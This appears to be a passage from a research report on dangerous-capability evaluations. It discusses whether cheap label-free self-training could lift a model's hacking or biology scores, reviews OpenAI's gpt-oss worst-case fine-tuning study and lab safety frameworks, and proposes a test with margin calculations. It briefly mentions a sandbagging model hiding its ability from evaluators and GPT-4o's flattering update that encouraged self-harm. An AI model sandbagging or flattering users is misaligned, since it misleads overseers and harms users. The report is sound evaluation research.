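| OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 | METR's agent tasks | 5% → 30% | 8 |
| Repeated submissions with feedback | Humanity's Last Exam | 24% → 50% | 3 |
| Simple self-distillation, largest gain | LiveCodeBench v6 | 42% → 55% | 1.7 |
| Repeated submissions without feedback | Humanity's Last Exam | 24% → 33% | 1.6 |
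| METR's work on post-trained GPT-4 | METR's agent tasks | 30% → 38% | 1.4 |

Only the GPT-4 Turbo result comes from a test of hacking ability. It is also the largest, but people tend to cite dramatic examples, and the starting score came from a weak agent program. The best result for label-free training on programming problems is similar in size to the smaller gaps. A safety margin that covers gaps like the one from OpenAI's post-training would also cover a label-free gain of that size.

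### Settings that papers leave out

Readers can judge these gaps only if evaluators report how they ran the tests, and academic papers often don't. *Frontier Lag* examined 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. Among the papers with full text available to the audit, only 18.4% gave the date of testing. Of those that tested reasoning models, 21.2% reported whether reasoning was switched on.

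The models were also often old. The median paper's model trailed the best one publicly available at the time of testing by about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the lag is growing. In the smaller group of papers that stated their test dates, the lag was about a third as large. By the audit's estimate, about half of the abstracts still draw conclusions about "AI" in general.

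*Frontier Lag* calls this mismatch a publication elicitation gap. The gap concerns which models and settings papers report. The audit reran no tests, so it doesn't show how much higher the scores would have been. *Frontier Lag* also illustrates how small shortfalls could compound. If each of nine settings brings out 90% of what it could, and the effects are independent, the test shows 0.9⁹, or 39%, of the model's ability. *Frontier Lag* warns that real settings interact and can partly make up for one another.

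### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The most direct evidence on how far training can raise dangerous-capability scores comes from OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues removed the model's refusals, then used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as they could in biology and, separately, in hacking. They trained it with the methods OpenAI applies to its own reasoning models.

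For biology, they trained gpt-oss to browse the web while it reasoned, using the question sets and laboratory protocols described earlier. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a system or decode a file to find a hidden string. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

They compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" risk level in both areas. In biology they also compared it with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

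| Test | Trained gpt-oss against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge of biology, multiple choice | One point higher | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Free-response biology questions | Lower | Within error of all three |
| Troubleshooting of unpublished procedures | Lower | Significantly higher |
| Four tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
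| Professional hacking challenges | Lower | No comparison |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Both scored 0% | No comparison |

Training raised the biology scores substantially, but Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the model no longer refusing and to the browsing tool. The model remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill.

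The improvement on professional hacking challenges was small enough to be chance. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals couldn't help. Browsing didn't help either. The trained model did not browse in 74% of attempts and found something useful in 4%. Most of its failures came from poor general habits, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and giving up too soon on promising approaches.

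Wallace and colleagues tried other ways of raising the hacking scores. They fine-tuned the model on successful attempts by a precursor of o3, and had gpt-oss choose among several possible actions at each step. No method added more than four points. They also estimated how many attempts per challenge the model would need to solve 75% of the professional set, using the formula

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

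where p is the success rate of one attempt. With α = 1, attempts are independent. A smaller α means that repeated attempts tend to fail on the same challenges. If p were 20%, independent attempts would reach 75% after about six tries, but with α = 0.3 it would take about 440. The fit to gpt-oss's real scores gave 367. Wallace and colleagues consider that many attempts feasible for someone searching public code for flaws, but a deterrent for someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

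Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss's weights might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but would not substantially advance the frontier, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish them. They gave the other open models no equivalent training, so the comparison overstates how much gpt-oss adds, which strengthens their conclusion about marginal risk. The comparison is less informative about absolute risk, which they caution could still grow through a series of small steps.

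The hacking scores are out of date. In 2026 a later checkpoint of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's simulated network attacks, including one that no model had solved before. AISI had already tested an earlier checkpoint of the model, and points out that such jumps can happen without a new release. This is the case described earlier, in which a developer keeps training after an evaluation.

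### Whether the gpt-oss study limits label-free training

OpenAI's simulated attacker had everything a label-free trainer would have, as well as correct answers, expert data, web browsing and a large budget. In earlier experiments, having correct answers rarely made training worse. Wen and colleagues found that training on a model's own labels worked about a point less well than training on true ones, and Xu and colleagues found little difference between filtering by majority vote and by true answers. If training with true rewards barely moved gpt-oss's hacking scores, training on the same challenges without true rewards would probably not do much better.

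The result is still not an upper bound, because Wallace and colleagues did not try simple self-distillation on gpt-oss. That method trains a model on its own raw samples, which changes its probabilities in a different way from training with rewards. The smaller gpt-oss-20b improved by at most about five points on programming problems after self-distillation. That doesn't suggest that OpenAI overlooked a large gain, though programming contests are an imperfect guide to hacking.

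The amount of training data is a more serious gap. Wallace and colleagues list the size and variety of their training sets first among the study's limitations. Both were limited because experts have to prepare tasks with known solutions. Label-free training doesn't need the solutions, so it could use many more tasks. A run on 50,000 unanswered questions might improve skills that 264 challenges did not cover. But He and colleagues found that large training sets made majority-vote training more likely to collapse, so extra questions help only if the trainer can keep the run stable.

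Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They say it is unclear whether difficulty obtaining training data is a real obstacle to misuse. If it is, label-free training matters because it removes that obstacle. Otherwise, attackers could train on correct answers and would have less reason to do without them.

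The study also covers only one model, gpt-oss, which had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning before release. Such models have gained least from label-free training, so the small changes in gpt-oss are weak evidence about open models with lighter post-training. Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. Most open models therefore have no worst-case score to compare with a label-free gain.

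### Hacking compared with biology and chemistry

Many hacking tasks come with an automatic check for success, which an attacker can use as an external reward. An evaluator can use the same check to run long tests with many retries, as in the hacking tests that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, where agents found out whether they had succeeded. Both the attacker and the evaluator would usually gain more from this check than from label-free training.

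Self-training might change the habits that held gpt-oss back in hacking, since a model that sometimes manages its time well could learn to do so more often. But OpenAI's training with true rewards was aimed at the same tasks and hardly improved performance on them, while newer models from ordinary development have improved greatly. Self-training provides a weaker signal than true rewards, so it would be surprising if it worked on the same weights after they had failed.

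Advice on biology or chemistry rarely comes with an immediate check. The nearest comparison in McFadyen and colleagues' experiments is HealthBench, where doctors wrote the marking criteria. Larger token limits added almost nothing. Repeated submissions did raise the best score in each run, but models often wrote a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. They had the better answer within reach and could not tell that it was better. A confidence reward relies on exactly that judgement, so this is a bad sign for label-free training on similar tasks. (HealthBench tests clinical advice, not laboratory work, and a language model did the marking, so the comparison is loose.)

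Self-training is also limited by missing knowledge, because a model cannot learn a new fact from its own samples. Browsing accounted for much of gpt-oss's improvement in biology but did not improve its hacking, which suggests that looking up facts matters more in biology. Casper and colleagues describe research in which filtering the pretraining data left models with much less knowledge of hazardous biology, yet a filtered model could still answer questions when the relevant text was in its prompt. A search tool could therefore restore an ability that self-training would not.

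But evaluators can't assume that a filtered model lacks the knowledge. OpenAI roughly halved the data from several biology-related sources when it trained gpt-oss, and the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. Wallace and colleagues take this to suggest that an attacker would not quickly gain much by adding biology texts back, though they acknowledge that such training might achieve more than their reinforcement learning did. If the knowledge survived the filtering, self-training might make the model use it more reliably.

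OpenAI tried majority voting on the multiple-choice test of practical biology knowledge, and it did not improve the score. The answers to that test can be hard to find in print. Voting might help more where the facts are familiar and the hard part is reasoning from them. An evaluator can check this by trying majority voting on each set of questions before training anything.

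## What evaluators' rules require, and how a self-training test would fit

The rules evaluators follow partly determine whether they try self-training on a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written and published a framework for testing their models and acting on the results, which they can change. The European Union's Code of Practice sets requirements for the companies that sign it.

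### What the texts require

The table compares how OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the EU code deal with elicitation. The wording for the code comes from a summary in *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a review of eight developers by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute.

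| Text | Effort required | Fine-tuning | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors" | Yes, if OpenAI will release the weights | No set size |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" | Not named | An adjustable "safety buffer" below each critical level |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk | Not named | No set size |
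| EU code | "state-of-the-art elicitation methods", matched to likely misusers | One of several examples | Part of the risk tiers |

None of these passages mentions training on a model's own outputs. Such training could count as fine-tuning or as one of the "other augmentations", so the rules allow a self-training test but do not require one.

OpenAI comes closest to requiring a self-training test, at least for open models. It also treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and promises to reassess its evaluations as techniques improve. But under a footnote, models that OpenAI fine-tunes or distils from one that stayed below its High threshold ordinarily need no further safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe that their capability has risen significantly. If cheap self-training can raise capability, there is less reason to presume that these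 models need no further measures.

Google DeepMind checks for material changes in capability after a round of post-training, so it would probably notice if its own self-training had made a model much stronger. It also accepts that others may put "significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities" than its evaluators do, and concludes that evaluations need to be conservative.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy called for spending 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between the tested model and the threshold. For a model that cost $50 million to train, 1% would be about $500,000, which would pay for many label-free runs. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced both numbers with general requirements to match the efforts of likely adversaries and to estimate informally how further research would change the results. It explained that the science of evaluations was "not currently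 mature enough" to determine how large the buffer should be.

According to a review in Anthropic's (2026) history of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, some evaluations in the first year under the old rules lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several samples, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, still required a model to be "sufficiently far away" from a threshold before Anthropic could release it under its ordinary safeguards.

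Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026, and version 3.4 has no specific rule on elicitation. It relies instead on risk reports every three to six months. Anthropic describes its tiered system for evaluating capabilities in a separate framework, published to comply with a California law. For novel chemical and biological weapons, the policy recommends security strong enough that even well-resourced groups would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe with "stolen or modified model weights".

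General wording is common across the industry. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports commitments on elicitation in seven of twelve company policies. A sample framework from METR (2025), which uses the EU code's terms, calls for "appropriate safety margins".

For some models, these rules no longer produce a ceiling. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) concluded that the company "cannot rule out" critical hacking capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A self-training test would add little in such cases. It is more useful when a developer still maintains that a model falls short of a threshold, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5 on novel weapons.

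### Whether a test can set an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot set upper bounds on a model's capabilities, because evaluators have no principled way to know that elicitation was as good as possible. Label-free training is an example. Zuo and colleagues published their test-time reinforcement learning method in April 2025, so nobody testing a model in 2024 could have tried it.

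Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that a safety margin gives enough warning. A margin helps only if a model shows weaker, precursor abilities well before it shows dangerous ones. They point out that a better elicitation method could improve both kinds of ability at once. A model could then go from below the alarm level to above the threshold in one step, and the person using it might have no reason to report it.

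Redwood Research, by contrast, defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on how well particular models will do in a particular deployment. To get the bound, a developer replaces the people it worries about with a test team that is at least as capable. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than the terrorists, and both groups can read about better fine-tuning methods when researchers publish them.

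This reasoning works for a fixed deployment but has to be repeated as methods improve. Redwood Research concedes that no test team can stand in for "the entirety of the ML research community". Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly judge a model by what a motivated bad actor could get out of it.

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) show how a developer could turn such a bound into an explicit argument. Their example is the claim that a model cannot make a technical non-expert as effective at hacking as an apprentice in cybersecurity. They divide this claim into smaller ones about the tasks, test conditions and scores, until each is supported by evidence. They also list "defeaters", reasons the evidence might not support the claim.

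In their template, the amount of elicitation depends on the attacker. Evaluators can stop early if the attackers are amateurs, but they need state-of-the-art elicitation, including fine-tuning, if the attackers are sophisticated. Ideally, evaluators stop only when no known approach would predictably bring a large improvement. Label-free training is now a known approach, though its largest gains have come on base and instruct models.

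Several of the defeaters concern fine-tuning. A state may have better training data than the evaluator, such as a private database of software vulnerabilities. The demonstrations may not suit the way the model works, or the training may fail to carry over to new tasks. People who discover better methods may keep them secret. Goemans and colleagues suggest allowing for secret methods and better data by setting conservative thresholds, so that a somewhat higher score in the real world would not be dangerous. Better data is less of a problem with label-free training, because it needs no private answers.

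The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for misuse by people, although they think current evaluations are very likely to miss dangerous abilities. Their objection is strong against a claim about everything a model could ever do, but much weaker against a claim that amateurs with $10,000 and published methods will not exceed a certain score in the next six months. An evaluator can test that narrower claim by spending more than $10,000 on the same methods. Nobody can test a similar claim with much confidence if it covers states with secret methods or periods of many years.

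### A test evaluators could run

None of the developers' frameworks describes a test for label-free gains, but evaluators could build one from methods they already use:

1. Collect harmless tasks that need the same skills as the dangerous ones. For hacking these could be public capture-the-flag exercises, and for biology, ordinary laboratory protocols with errors in them. Use some as training prompts without answers, and keep others, with an answer key, for testing.
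2. Test the untrained weights with refusals removed, enough tokens and a marking program that accepts any reasonable format. Record pass@1, a majority vote where answers are short, and pass@k for the number of attempts an attacker could make.
3. Train copies of the model with at least two label-free methods, at several budgets, and repeat each run.
4. Save checkpoints often and stop each run before its accuracy collapses.
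5. Test the best checkpoint at each budget in the same ways as the untrained weights, and compare like with like.

Using two methods matters because one can fail on a task where another works, as ordinary majority-vote training did for one model on the Minerva benchmark. Testing several budgets shows whether the gain is still growing at the largest one. OpenAI already reports some results this way. For GPT-5.6, it published "a curve across different levels of effort" instead of a single score, although it varied the model's reasoning effort, not the amount of further training.

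Unlike an attacker without an answer key, the evaluator can use a small set of answered questions, separate from the final test, to choose the best checkpoint. The measured gain will therefore be somewhat larger than most attackers would achieve, but overestimating the gain is safer than underestimating it.

Training on harmless tasks lets outside researchers repeat the experiment and spares the evaluator from training on dangerous material. The trained copies may still be more dangerous than the original, so they need the same security. If possible, the evaluator should also run them on the dangerous-capability test, because a gain on harmless tasks may not carry over.

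### Setting the margin

The following numbers are invented to show the calculation. Suppose the evaluator tests a model on 400 harmless questions.

| Version | One attempt | Majority vote | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40% | 52% | 60% |
| Trained for $100 | 46% | 53% | 63% |
| Trained for $1,000 | 53% | 56% | 67% |
| Trained for $10,000 | 55% | 57% | 68% |

Spending $10,000 on training raises pass@1 by 15 points, but an evaluator who has already taken a majority vote will have seen most of that gain. For an attacker who can't check answers, the best score rises 5 points, from 52% to 57%. For one who can check five attempts, it rises 8 points. The evaluator needs a separate calculation for each kind of attacker, using the matching column.

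Take the attacker who can't check answers. The rise from 52% to 57% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.22. As in the first section's example, suppose that the dangerous threshold corresponds to a score of 60% on the dangerous-capability test and the alarm level is 50%. The model scored 42%, this time by majority vote. The existing margin allows the odds to grow by a factor of 1.5. If the evaluator meant that margin for other kinds of progress, such as better tools, it has to add room for self-training:

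alarm odds = threshold odds / (factor for other progress × factor for self-training)

The threshold odds are 60/40, or 1.5, so the alarm odds are 1.5 / (1.5 × 1.22) = 0.82, which is an alarm level of 45%. The model's 42% is still below that level.

But the 5-point gain is only an estimate. Suppose training turned 10% of the answers from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong. With 400 questions, the standard error is about 1.9 points, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is a gain of 8.8 points. A gain that large would multiply the odds by 1.43 and lower the alarm level to 41%. The model would then set off the alarm, and the developer would have to investigate further or prepare safeguards. With the same percentages on 1,600 questions, the alarm level would be 43% and the model would pass by one point.

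This calculation assumes that self-training multiplies the odds by the same factor on harmless and dangerous tasks. The factor on dangerous tasks could be smaller if the model lacks the dangerous knowledge, or larger if the dangerous test has more room for improvement. Evaluators can avoid this assumption by testing the trained copies on the dangerous tasks. They should also avoid counting self-training twice if their margin for other progress already covers new training methods.

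### What the test would cost

Testing two methods at three budgets, with three runs for each combination, would take 18 runs. At budgets of $100, $1,000 and $10,000 per run, the training would cost $66,600 in total. These budgets are reasonable for a small or medium-sized open model. The earlier estimate of $40 to $900 for fine-tuning was for a model with 3 billion active parameters, so one run on a model with 100 billion would cost roughly $1,300 to $30,000.

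For long agent tasks, measuring the gain can cost more than producing it. AISI's long hacking runs cost about $10 each on average. At that price, five attempts at each of 400 tasks would cost $20,000 per version of the model. Testing four versions, the untrained model and the best copy at each of three budgets, would cost $80,000. That is still far below the seven-figure budget of the adversary in OpenAI's gpt-oss study.

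Time may limit evaluators more than money does. Anthropic lengthened the interval between its evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed elicitation. OpenAI runs automated tests before every covered release and uses slower "deep dives" to check the findings. A self-training test belongs with the deep dives, and an evaluator could repeat it when a model is much stronger than the last one or when someone publishes a better method.

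### How the test could mislead

If the trained copies do no better than the untrained model, the untrained model may already be performing as well as it can. Or the evaluator may have chosen a bad temperature, the wrong method or tasks too unlike the dangerous ones. A model that is sandbagging and never shows its ability in the samples would give the same result.

An evaluator can rule out some of these explanations by first running the procedure on a model that is known to improve with it. Redwood Research similarly recommends testing elicitation methods in general on models that researchers have built to underperform. For self-distillation on programming tasks, Qwen3-30B-Instruct would be a natural choice because Zhang and colleagues at Apple reported a gain of about 13 points. If the evaluator's version of the method doesn't reproduce most of that gain, its failure on a new model is weak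 evidence about that model.

Developers may also have a commercial interest in finding no gain. Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators could choose tasks on which a model does badly. A developer could just as easily choose a weak training method. This would be harder if the developer had to publish its methods and budgets before the test, or let an outside group choose them.

The greatest risk is that people will conclude from a small measured gain that training cannot make the model dangerous. The test covers only particular methods, budgets and attackers, and does not measure what someone could achieve by training the model on expert answers.

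### The case for using correct answers instead

An evaluator with a fixed budget might do better to use supervised fine-tuning, or reinforcement learning with true rewards, than label-free training. In the experiments described earlier, training on correct answers usually worked about as well as label-free training or slightly better. A test that trains on correct answers therefore covers attackers who have them and gives a good idea of what attackers without them could achieve. It also avoids the collapses that make label-free training hard to control.

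This argument is strongest for hacking, where an evaluator can train with a real check on success and label-free training would be a small addition.

It is weaker where good answers are scarce. An evaluator with 300 answered questions and 20,000 unanswered ones can use all of them only with label-free training. Redwood Research also points out that a model may do worse by imitating human demonstrations than by using strategies that suit its own strengths. In one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did. Training on human demonstrations could remove such habits, which training on the model's own attempts preserves.

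An evaluator could reasonably train on correct answers first and then run one label-free method on the same prompts. If the label-free copy does no better than the supervised one across several similar models, the evaluator can drop label-free training for models of that kind. If it does better on some tasks, supervised fine-tuning gives too low a ceiling on those tasks, and the evaluator should spend more on label-free training for them.

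### Open weights and hosted models

The size of the margin depends on how long the ceiling has to last. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights and can test them again when a better training method appears. If the new score is too high, the developer can add safeguards, stop offering fine-tuning or withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI rolled back in 2025 after an update made it excessively flattering and led it to encourage self-harm. They contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model with more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but existing copies would remain in use.

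Suppose new label-free methods multiply a model's odds of success by 1.2 every six months, a rate that is also invented. A developer that retests a hosted model every six months needs a margin for one such step, which puts the alarm level at 56% when the threshold is 60%. For an open model whose ceiling has to last two years, the factor is 1.2⁴, or 2.07, and the alarm level falls to 42%. For four years it falls to 26%. Testers can measure the first step with current methods but have to forecast the later ones.

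Goemans and colleagues therefore want more foresight in a safety case for an open model. Under OpenAI's framework, releasing a model's weights or letting customers fine-tune it can also require a new assessment. So a developer that has tested a model only as a hosted product should run the self-training test before doing either.

Hosted models keep their advantage only while the weights are secure and the developer is willing to act. If the weights are stolen, the ceiling has to hold against anyone who obtains a copy, as it would for an open model. Goemans and colleagues also warn that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model. A promise to test again is therefore more useful if the developer states in advance which score would lead it to restrict the model.

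An open model's ceiling may not need to hold indefinitely, because newer open models could supersede the model. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open models trail the frontier by only 6 to 12 months. But a developer who relies on this assumes that someone else will soon release a model at least as dangerous. Such a release would reduce the harm the developer's own model adds, but would not make that model safer. The evaluator should test an open model at the largest budget it can manage before release, while the developer can still keep the weights private.
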